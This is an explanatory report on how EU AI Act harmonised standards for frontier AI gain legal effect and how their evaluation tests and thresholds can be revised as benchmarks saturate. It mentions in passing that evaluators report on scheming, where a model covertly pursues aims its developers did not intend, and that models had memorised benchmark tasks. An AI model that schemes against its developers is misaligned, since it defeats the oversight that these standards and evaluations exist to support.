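# Keeping technical standards for frontier AI up to date: revision mechanisms and their legal effects in the EU

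## How a technical standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a machine or running a quality system. Companies are normally free to ignore it. But European Union law can require authorities to assume that anyone who follows a standard meets the corresponding part of the law, unless the authorities can show otherwise. The EU has used this technique since the 1980s for toys, machinery and other products, and now also uses it for artificial intelligence.

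The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has one set of rules for AI systems, strictest for "high-risk" systems such as software for recruitment or credit assessment, and another for general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. The most capable of these models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, are subject to extra requirements on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. They are roughly what the industry calls frontier models. The first amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), followed in July 2026. Tristan Marcelin expects the Act to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, European Parliament Research, 2025, timeline updated October 2026).

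A European standard takes years to write, while the tests and safety practices for the most capable AI models change within months. Revising the standard solves only part of this problem, because the legal benefit attaches to a particular text through a particular procedure. After a faster revision, a provider may be unsure whether the benefit still holds.

### From legal duty to cited standard

The process starts with a duty that the Act states in general terms. Article 17, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling design, testing and monitoring after sale. The article lists the subjects these procedures must cover but leaves the provider to work out what makes a procedure adequate, and a standard can supply that detail.

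To obtain a harmonised standard, the European Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), identifying the legal requirements that the standards should cover. Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, only a European standard written on the basis of such a request counts as a harmonised standard. A standard that JTC 21 or anyone else produced on its own initiative would therefore give no presumption of conformity, however good it was.

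CEN and CENELEC draft standards for the AI Act in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, civil society and academia join it through their national standardisation bodies. According to the European Commission, several EU officials serve as "European Counsellors" in the committee. They attend its plenary and working group meetings, watch for quality problems and check that drafts fit the Act, but do not write the text.

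Agreements between the European and international standards organisations allow JTC 21 to refer to an international standard or adopt one whole, and the Commission prefers this where the content fits. For quality management, the Commission asked for a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for AI management systems, has different aims and definitions from Article 17. Using the existing standard would have been the quickest route. International work on model evaluation could be ruled out in the same way.

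After CEN and CENELEC approve and publish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it properly reflects the law. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference, but not its text, in the Official Journal of the EU. This step is called citation. Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself give the standard legal effect under the Act.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to complete this chain, and it took about three years from first request to citation. The Commission issued the original request in 2023 (Implementing Decision C(2023)3215) and later revised it to match the final Act. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported its publication on 30 July. Commission Implementing Decision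 (EU) 2026/2274 made the presumption of conformity available on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafting took up most of the three years, and the final step, citation, took about three months.

### How far the presumption reaches

Under Article 40(1), following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity. The amended wording, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, makes this presumption available to two groups. Providers of high-risk AI systems can use it for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Providers of general-purpose AI models can use it for the obligations in Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3, which contain Articles 53 and 55.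 For both groups, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

A provider that follows every clause of a cited standard still has no presumption of conformity on points the standard leaves out. Suppose that CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard on adversarial testing of models, and the Commission cited it. A provider that followed it would have the presumption for that part of its evaluation duty, but not for incident reporting or server security. Each cited AI Act standard has an annex that maps the legal requirements to the standard's clauses, which helps readers see what the presumption covers. Anyone who changes the clauses must also keep the annex accurate.

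The Commission has explained that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so that a public authority has to disprove conformity. An authority with good evidence can still do so, but the provider need not justify its choice of method from first principles each time somebody asks. In a reply that the European Ombudsman published, the Commission overstated this effect by writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

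It can be unclear how far the presumption of conformity extends, even for a standard that the Commission has cited, such as EN 18286. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3 of Chapter III, but for high-risk systems Article 40(1) mentions only Section 2. A recital of the Commission's standardisation request also ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. However, the Commission requested this standard for Article 17 and then cited it, and a subparagraph that Parliament and Council added to Article 40(2) in 2026 refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. The legislator seems to have assumed that the presumption covers quality management. Article 40(1) does not fully support that reading, so a cautious provider will read the citation decision and the mapping annex before relying on the standard for Article 17.

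### The duties of model providers and the problem of the state of the art

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also supply information to companies that build the model into their own systems, maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform these companies, unless the model has systemic risk. Annexes XI and XII set the minimum contents of the documentation and of the information for companies, and the Commission can amend both annexes by delegated act as technology develops.

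Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

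Under the evaluation duty, providers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A standardised protocol needs a settled text that different people can apply in the same way. The state of the art is whatever competent evaluators currently regard as good practice, and it shifts without anyone adopting a decision. A protocol may therefore meet both requirements when a committee finishes it, then stop reflecting the state of the art even though its text has not changed. For instance, a set of hacking exercises that separated dangerous models from harmless ones can no longer do so once every new model solves all of them.

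When a cited standard falls behind the state of the art, its legal effect depends on how Article 40(1) is read. On one reading, a provider that follows the standard keeps the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the citation. This protects the provider, but authorities have to accept outdated tests or gather the evidence to rebut the presumption. On another reading, an outdated standard no longer "covers" a duty to use state-of-the-art methods, so the presumption no longer extends to that duty, even if the Commission has not withdrawn the citation. This keeps the duty meaningful, but a provider could lose its protection on a date that no public document records.

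The first reading is more persuasive because EU standardisation law has a formal procedure for withdrawing or restricting a citation, which would have little purpose if citations lapsed on their own. Still, Article 40 does not settle the matter, and a provider would be unwise to treat an old citation as proof that its tests are good enough. Under either reading, there needs to be a way to change the technical content soon after practice changes, with a visible date and a known legal effect for each change.

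### Where matters stand in December 2026

EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act to reach citation. The Commission announced this on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The standard concerns organisations that provide AI systems and is part of a wider suite. The Commission's request covers ten areas:

- risk management
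- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

All ten concern high-risk AI systems. The request does not cover the duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55, although Article 40(1) would allow a presumption of conformity with them. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for the high-risk requirements without undue delay. For the model obligations, it must do so "as applicable", which leaves it some discretion over whether and when to act. Until standards exist, model providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance, or satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

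Providers of high-risk systems therefore have a cited standard more than a year before their main obligations begin. No harmonised standard for model providers is in preparation under the current request, even though their obligations have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Luca Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Euronews, 2026).

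Late standards were one of the main reasons for the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explained that the delay in standards, guidance and national authorities had made compliance heavier than expected. They therefore postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law. Changing these dates took a full legislative procedure, which would be a poor way to deal with an outdated evaluation method.

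The Omnibus did not change Article 40(1). Its main addition on standards is a new subparagraph in Article 40(2), which requires the Commission to request deliverables that help companies comply jointly with the high-risk rules and EU product legislation. According to the recitals, those deliverables should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited under each law. The aim is to spare manufacturers duplicate tests and paperwork. As a side effect, which the recitals do not discuss, a joint standard will depend on at least two others, and revising any of them may force a revision of the joint standard.

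The European Parliament and the Council moved most AI requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation, for which no AI standards yet exist. Until they do, a bridging rule lets high-risk AI systems under that regulation obtain a presumption of conformity by following either standards cited under the AI Act or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The rule is a useful precedent for designing a changeover because it specifies the old source of protection, the new one and the event that ends the overlap. However, it sets no calendar date, so manufacturers have to watch for that event.

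Under the revised Article 43(3), a standard can affect who assesses a product, as well as the burden of proof. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. The manufacturer could therefore need an outside assessor if there is a gap in the AI standards, which adds cost and delay.

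The Omnibus changed less for frontier models. It left Articles 53 and 55 as adopted in 2024, including the reference to the state of the art, and did not change Article 51, which sets out which models count as having systemic risk. The one relevant change is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of its adequacy. The recitals confirm that a code gives no presumption of conformity.

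### Four questions to ask of an updating mechanism

A mechanism for updating standards should be judged by its legal effect as well as its speed. A web page that experts edit every week would be faster than any committee, but a company could hardly defend itself by citing the page. Four questions cover what a provider and an authority each need to know.

Legal certainty depends mainly on whether a provider can know which text applies on a given date. For EN 18286 it can, because the citation has a date and names the 2026 edition. A provider that followed the same text in August 2026, before it was cited, could use it as a good quality manual but gained no presumption of conformity. The applicable text is harder to identify when a standard refers to outside material that others can change, or when part of the standard has its own timetable. A provider should be able to reconstruct, years later,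 exactly what the text required on the day it released a model.

Following a standard often gives the presumption of conformity for only some duties, because of the limit in Article 40(1). An updated test may be better than its predecessor and still lie outside the cited text. A provider that adopts it improves its safety work but has to explain the new test, while a competitor that keeps the old one has the stronger legal position. Any mechanism that produces this result discourages updating, which defeats its purpose.

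*How long does protection last after a change?* A provider may be partway through an evaluation when the standard changes. Article 111(2) addresses a similar problem for high-risk systems. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the new rules apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without further obligations, as long as the design does not change. Article 40 has no equivalent for a provider whose standard has changed, so the protection has to come from the decision that cites the new edition. A rule modelled on Article 111(2) would in any case do little for frontier models, because developers often modify them after release.

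Experts in JTC 21 settle the technical content of a standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. The EU courts can annul a Commission decision, but CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so a vote in one of their committees is not the act of an EU institution. Member States and the European Parliament can object formally to a harmonised standard. A company or civil society group has no such right and depends largely on access to the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which records a request that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made to the Commission in late November, shows that this access is a current concern. The more a mechanism moves technical choices from the cited text to a test catalogue or a separately maintained annex, the more it matters who controls that material and whether outsiders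 can see how they change it.

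## Sorting requirements by how fast they go out of date

Most of a frontier AI standard does not need fast revision. A duty to evaluate a model before release can remain in place for many years, but the benchmark that a provider uses for the evaluation (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may stop being informative within two years. If both are in the same clause, nobody can replace the benchmark without reopening text that the Commission has cited. The standard's designers should therefore first sort the requirements by expected lifetime and keep the short-lived ones out of text that is slow to change.

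Suppose a standard for model providers contains a clause on cyberattacks. It requires a test of whether a model can carry out an attack in several steps, such as breaking into a network, moving from one machine to the next and copying out data. The clause is invented, but the evaluation duty in Article 55 could well lead to one like it. It can mix five layers:

| Layer | In the cyberattack clause | Rough lifetime | Place |
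|---|---|---|---|
| Process duty | Evaluate the model before release and record the result | Five years or more | Fixed text |
| Risk category | Cyberattacks | Two to five years | Fixed text |
| Evaluation method | Let the model work with tools in a simulated network, without human help | One to three years | Criteria in fixed text, details in an updatable part |
| Named test | "CyberChain-100", an invented benchmark of 100 tasks | Six months to two years | Update route |
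| Numerical limit | Safeguards apply from 50 solved tasks | No longer than the test | Update route |

The lifetimes are estimates, because no standard for frontier models has existed long enough to go out of date. The estimates are most reliable for named tests and least reliable for process duties.

Evaluation methods need to be split between fixed text, which can set out what a good method has to achieve, and an updatable part, which holds details such as the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. For legal certainty, the fixed text must also state where to find the current test, who may change it and from what date a change applies.

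Even risk categories need an occasional review. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that about a year later evaluators were reporting on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that the framework did not cover it.

Numerical limits usually depend on a test. For example, a limit of "50 solved tasks" is meaningful only for a particular set of 100 tasks. The compute threshold in the AI Act needs no test, but more and more models exceed it as training compute grows.

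### How often developers rewrite their own rules

Developers can change their own safety rules without a committee vote or a citation, so how often they do it gives some idea of how fast such rules change when procedure does not slow them down. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which set out what capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release, how the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

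Developers revise at different rates. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks. Google DeepMind has taken seven to nine months between versions, while Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each took between twelve and sixteen months to issue a second one. Five of the twelve developers have never issued a second version. Most of those that revise do so well within the three years that EN 18286 took from request to citation.

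At least one developer, Microsoft, has lengthened the review interval it sets itself. In its first framework, the company promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, which it described as aligning with regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, so Microsoft may have lengthened its interval to match the legal minimum.

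Some developers also set intervals for assessing their models. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, or after six months' worth of improvements made after training. Version 3.0 of its policy instead calls for a risk report every three to six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed in 2024 to evaluate its systems every quarter but dropped that interval in 2026. The intervals developers have set have been six months or less, so a procedure for updating tests should be able to keep up with them.

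Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded each one as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. A language model did the first round of coding. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence, and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was "silent" if someone who read only that account would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

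For eight of the pairs, the developer had published such an account. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent. For 134 of the silent changes, the account did mention the commitment or the group it belonged to. The other 118, or 30% of all material changes, were entirely silent. For example, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access for testing. The next version left only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

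Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to just under half of all material changes. Developers weakened commitments silently in 70% of cases and strengthened them silently in 52%. On the narrower count of silent changes, the figures are 33% and 30%, so developers seem to mention the subject about as often in both cases, but to state less clearly what changed when they weaken a commitment.

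The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu settled the disputed cases alone and no other human coded the material independently. When two other language models coded a sample, their agreement with the final codes on whether a change was announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The result also depends on the unit of counting, and counting by section of the document gives a silent share of 49%. The figures exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The safer conclusion is that a reader often cannot reconstruct a revision from the developer's summary. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change with its direction, and a standards body could adopt the same rule for any part of a standard that it updates often.

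Governance commitments, which are mostly process duties, account for 86 material changes, more than triggers and thresholds (69), mitigations (69) or evaluation methods (65). This does not necessarily contradict the five-layer sorting, because the figures are counts, not rates, and many governance changes would leave a well-drafted duty intact. For example, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". A standard that required a body with power to stop a release, without naming the body, would not have needed revision after that change.

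Developers have repeatedly replaced numerical limits with words instead of better numbers. Google DeepMind originally defined one threshold as AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024, and later compared that progress only with "historical rates". xAI originally accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and later replaced this with a general test of acceptable risk. A standards committee that had no quick way to change a number would also be tempted to replace it with words.

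### How tests wear out

Named tests need the fastest route because AI capabilities are growing quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times over the three years that EN 18286 took, increasing by a factor of about 500. The trend may not hold for that long, but even half as many doublings would make a cyber exercise designed at the start of drafting far too easy by the end.

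Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the final broad academic benchmark made up of questions with a single checkable answer, because leading models already scored over 90% on its popular predecessor, MMLU. Experts around the world wrote the 2,500 questions. The organisers first tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The best score in the paper of early 2025 was 8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

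The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the organisers had lowered the first scores by removing the questions that models could answer, and the later model could use tools. Even so, a 50% limit would have looked safely out of reach to a drafter in early 2025, and a model passed it within 22 months.

A test can also fail because its content is faulty or has leaked. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidates. It became a standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

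OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not include. OpenAI also had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training.

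The faulty share applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI had picked because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not fairly solve any of those, the highest fair score would be about 84%, close to what the leading models had already scored. Further gains would then reflect exposure to the answers more than skill.

Epoch AI also labels the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*. The research group runs 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded the software around the model in February 2026. A benchmark's name therefore does not specify how to run it, so a standard that names a test must also state the version, the subset of tasks and the technical set-up.

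How often benchmarks become saturated depends on how saturation is defined. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models and their scores are close to the highest level observed. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 if the two scores tie and approaches 0 as they move apart. The paper classes saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

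Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 were at that level, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. The difference between the age groups is not statistically significant, and the totals depend on the settings. Changing the weight given to test size moved about four in five benchmarks to a different band, although their ranking stayed much the same. The result is better evidence for planning to replace benchmarks within two years than for any particular failure rate.

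Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not do much to stop it going out of date. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well public and private benchmarks held up, though they had only four private ones. Larger benchmarks held up better, as did those compiled by experts. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, and a standards committee could follow the same advice.

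### Naming a test or leaving it open

Because named tests go out of date quickly, a committee may prefer not to name any. It can write the requirement as an outcome ("the model does not give attackers significant help") or as a process ("the provider assesses the risk of cyberattacks and documents its reasoning"). Such text stays valid when a benchmark fails, so the presumption of conformity continues without a change to the cited text. It also fits the Act's reference to the state of the art, because a provider can adopt a better test at once and still comply with the standard. Developers have no fixed target to train towards, and a provider with an unusual model does not have to run an unsuitable test.

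But such text is hard to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", or thresholds such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. The scores involve judgement, and several of the researchers had helped propose the risk-management model behind the criteria. But a standard with similar wording would be just as hard to check, and an authority would have to enforce it.

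OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with weapons of mass destruction, which Pistillo cites as wording that reasonable observers could interpret differently. Under an equally open clause on cyberattacks, two providers could run very different tests. One might give its model ten short puzzles and no tools, while the other gives its model two weeks in a simulated company network and has security experts improve the set-up. Both could claim to have assessed the risk and, if the Commission has cited the clause, both could claim the presumption of conformity. The authority would then have to prove that the ten puzzles were not enough, even though the standard doesn't specify what would be.

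A pure process requirement can also hide the short-lived content. If the standard only requires each provider to write and follow a safety framework, the tests and limits move into a company document. Zhu's findings suggest that the provider may then loosen a commitment without making this clear in its summary, while the standard remains unchanged.

Insurers have reason to want more detailed standards because they must compare customers before setting a price. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, call for prescriptive standards for AI agents and for bodies that maintain them. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The proposal depends on maintenance, since a detailed standard that nobody updates would combine the faults of both approaches.

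Supporters of open drafting have a good reply to the audit problem, which is that a standard can fix the criteria for choosing a test and let the tests change. Evidence on outdated benchmarks suggests four criteria: the test has enough tasks to distinguish between models, human experts have confirmed that each task is solvable, the model has not memorised the answers, and the test is still hard enough. An auditor can check each of these without knowing in advance which test the provider will choose.

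Fixed criteria leave some difficulties. A provider will be tempted to choose the easiest test that qualifies, so it should have to record its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. Calculating the saturation index requires scores from several leading models, which a single provider may not have for a sensitive cyber test. A rule such as a minimum share of tasks that the best known model fails would be easier to apply. Sometimes no test may qualify, so the clause must provide a fallback. Someone also has to decide whether each test meets the criteria, and an outside catalogue of qualifying tests could settle this for all providers at once.

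### The cyberattack clause in three forms

With a named test, the clause is short and easy to check:

> Before releasing a model, the provider shall run CyberChain-100, version 1.0. If the model solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks, the provider shall apply the safeguards in Clause 9.

The second form describes the method and sets criteria:

> Before releasing a model, the provider shall test whether it can carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human help. The test shall contain at least 100 tasks, each with several dependent steps and each already solved by human experts. It shall be hard enough that the best-performing known model fails at least 20% of the tasks. The provider shall check that the model cannot reproduce solutions from memory. Before testing, the provider shall set and justify the score at or above which it will apply the safeguards in Clause 9. If no test meets these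 criteria, the provider shall apply the safeguards, or show through expert adversarial testing that the model does not need them. The provider shall record the test, its version, the set-up and the reasons for its choice.

The third form states only the outcome:

> The provider shall ensure that the model does not give attackers significant help in carrying out multi-step cyberattacks.

Suppose the best model solved 20 of the 100 CyberChain tasks when the committee drafted the clause, but by the time the Commission cites the standard, the best model solves 95 and the fifth-best solves 90. Akhtar and colleagues' formula then gives a saturation index of about 0.83, so the benchmark is highly saturated.

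The outcome-only form does not need revising, but it also does not pressure providers to stop using CyberChain. A provider can keep running the old benchmark and argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

If the requirement sets criteria for the test instead of naming one, CyberChain no longer qualifies, because the best model fails only 5% of the tasks. The provider has to find a harder test or use the fallback, which it can do at once without a change to the cited text. However, the provider's position is less certain than under a named test, because an authority may later dispute the choice of test or the score that triggers safeguards.

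The named-test form still has some value after saturation, because a model that solves 95 tasks clearly has the capability in question and the clause rightly requires safeguards. But CyberChain cannot measure how much further the capability goes, so a model that can barely finish these exercises and one that could break into a well-defended hospital may get the same score and the same safeguards. A provider that has moved to a harder test must still run CyberChain for the presumption of conformity, and only a change to the text can remove that burden. The time this change takes runs from the day evaluators document the saturation to the day a provider can rely on the replacement.

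## Shortening review cycles and issuing amendments

If a harmonised standard names CyberChain-100, only CEN and CENELEC can remove the benchmark. They can issue a new edition, or an amendment that changes some clauses and leaves the rest in force. Either document normally goes through the same stages as the original standard, which take longer than a benchmark usually stays useful.

### The ordinary procedure

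Under the common rules of CEN and CENELEC, a European standard needs a public enquiry, a formal vote and ratification, according to the two organisations' annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. National standardisation bodies, such as DIN in Germany, cast the votes. A new standard takes about three years.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Commission, a national body or the committee proposes the work, and the committee decides whether to take it on | 1–3 months |
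| Drafting | A working group writes the text and settles disagreements | 1–2 years, often longer for a new subject |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Comment handling | The committee answers the comments and revises the text | 3–8 months |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC ratify and issue the standard, and national bodies adopt it | 1–2 months |
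| Periodic review | National bodies and the committee decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | After five years at the latest |

The rules set the length of the enquiry and the formal vote. The times for proposal, drafting, comment handling and publication are rough estimates.

Most of the time spent on EN 18286 came before the enquiry. According to Longterm Wiki, the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, 29 months after the Commission's first request in May 2023. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, eight and a half months after the enquiry opened, although CEN-CENELEC place the approval in June. The enquiry lasted 12 weeks, about 7% of the 41 months from request to citation.

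Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act at the start of the 29 months, so not all of that time went to drafting. But the committee also had difficulties of its own. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to national governments, describes a technically complex subject with no earlier standards to build on. Participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The deadline for the whole set of standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026.

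In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found further problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

By September 2025, CEN and CENELEC had shortened their administrative processing times and assigned more resources to the work. Such measures can save weeks, but they do little to resolve disagreements over content. Revising a frontier AI standard would raise similar disagreements, for instance over which cyber test to use and what score should trigger safeguards.

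### What a shorter review interval changes

CEN and CENELEC must review a European standard at least every five years and a technical specification, a less formal type of document, at least every three. ISO, the international standards organisation, applies the same limits under the ISO/IEC Directives. These intervals are maximums, so if a test fails after six months, the committee can start a revision without waiting for the review date.

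A shorter review interval is still useful when nobody has a reason to ask for a change. A provider whose models pass an easy test is unlikely to propose a harder one, and a fixed date at least makes the committee consider a change. But in the review, the committee only decides whether to revise the standard. It may confirm the old text, and if it decides to revise, drafting has yet to begin.

A longer review interval means that a standard's technical content is older when a revision replaces it. The committee has largely settled that content by the time the enquiry opens, and EN 18286 was published nine months after its enquiry opened. If a review starts *T* months after publication and the revision then takes *R* months up to citation, the old content is 9 + *T* + *R* months old when the new text takes over.

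If *R* is 41 months, as for EN 18286, a standard's content will be 110 months old by the time providers can rely on its successor under a five-year interval, and 74 months old under a two-year interval. Even if the committee started the revision on the day of publication, the content would be 50 months old by then. By comparison, a test named in a standard may stay useful for only six months to two years.

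A revision should be faster than a first edition because the scope, terms and structure already exist. If a revision takes 20 months and the interval is two years, the age falls to 53 months. That would be tolerable for a process duty and perhaps for a risk category, but it is still too long for a benchmark. Once the interval is short, reducing the age further requires faster revisions.

With very short intervals, the next review can also fall due before the committee has finished the current revision. This would happen if a revision took 41 months and reviews were due every 24. The experts would be revising without a break, and small organisations would find it hard to follow the work.

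### Corrigendum, amendment and new edition

CEN and CENELEC have three ways to change a published standard, which differ in what they may change and in the votes they need:

| Document | What it may change | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum | Errors and ambiguities that slipped in during drafting or printing | No enquiry or formal vote |
| Amendment | Agreed technical content in particular clauses | Enquiry and formal vote on the changes |
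| New edition | Anything in the standard | Enquiry and formal vote on the whole text |

Whether a change requires a corrigendum or an amendment depends on what the committee originally agreed. If it agreed that safeguards apply from 50 solved tasks and the printed standard has 500, a corrigendum can correct the number. If the committee agreed on 50 and now prefers 30, it needs an amendment, even though only one number changes.

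Because a corrigendum is much faster to issue than an amendment, a committee under pressure may want to present a new limit as the correction of an error. That would tighten or loosen a duty without a public enquiry, and a provider that had followed the published text in good faith would appear to have done its evaluation wrongly from the start. A corrigendum to a frontier AI standard should therefore identify the error and cite the record of the committee's original decision.

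An amendment saves time mainly because it limits the discussion. The committee writes a page or two instead of a whole standard, and participants in the enquiry cannot reopen clauses on incident reporting or security. However, the 12-week enquiry and the eight-week formal vote take as long for an amendment as for a whole standard.

Frequent amendments also make a standard harder to read. Unless CEN and CENELEC publish a consolidated version, a provider has to read the edition alongside each amendment. ISO generally allows no more than two separate amendments or corrigenda to one edition, and a further change then requires a new edition. Replacing a benchmark every year would reach that limit in two years, so a standard that JTC 21 adopted from ISO could not rely on yearly amendments.

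### Quicker documents without the presumption

A technical specification suits subjects on which practice is still developing. A technical committee writes it and the national bodies vote on it, but it needs no public enquiry. National bodies may keep national standards that conflict with it, which makes it easier for them to agree. CEN and CENELEC say it takes 24 months on average and 18 at best.

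That is about a year less than a European standard usually takes, but it is still a long time for a cyber benchmark. Votes do not seem to be the main cause of delay, since even a document without an enquiry normally takes two years.

A workshop agreement can be much quicker, often taking less than a year. Companies, researchers and other interested parties join a temporary workshop and agree on a text without a vote by the national bodies. The agreement is valid for three years, and CEN and CENELEC can extend it once for another three. Developers and evaluators could use one to set out a common way of running cyber tests while their methods are still changing. But the text reflects only the participants' views, and a few well-funded companies can easily make up most of a workshop.

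Neither document normally gives a presumption of conformity. Regulation 1025/2012 classifies both as "deliverables" other than European standards, so they cannot become harmonised standards. A provider can present its use of either document as evidence of good practice, but the authority does not have to accept this as a starting point. The content gains the presumption only if it later enters a cited standard or the Commission adopts it in a common specification.

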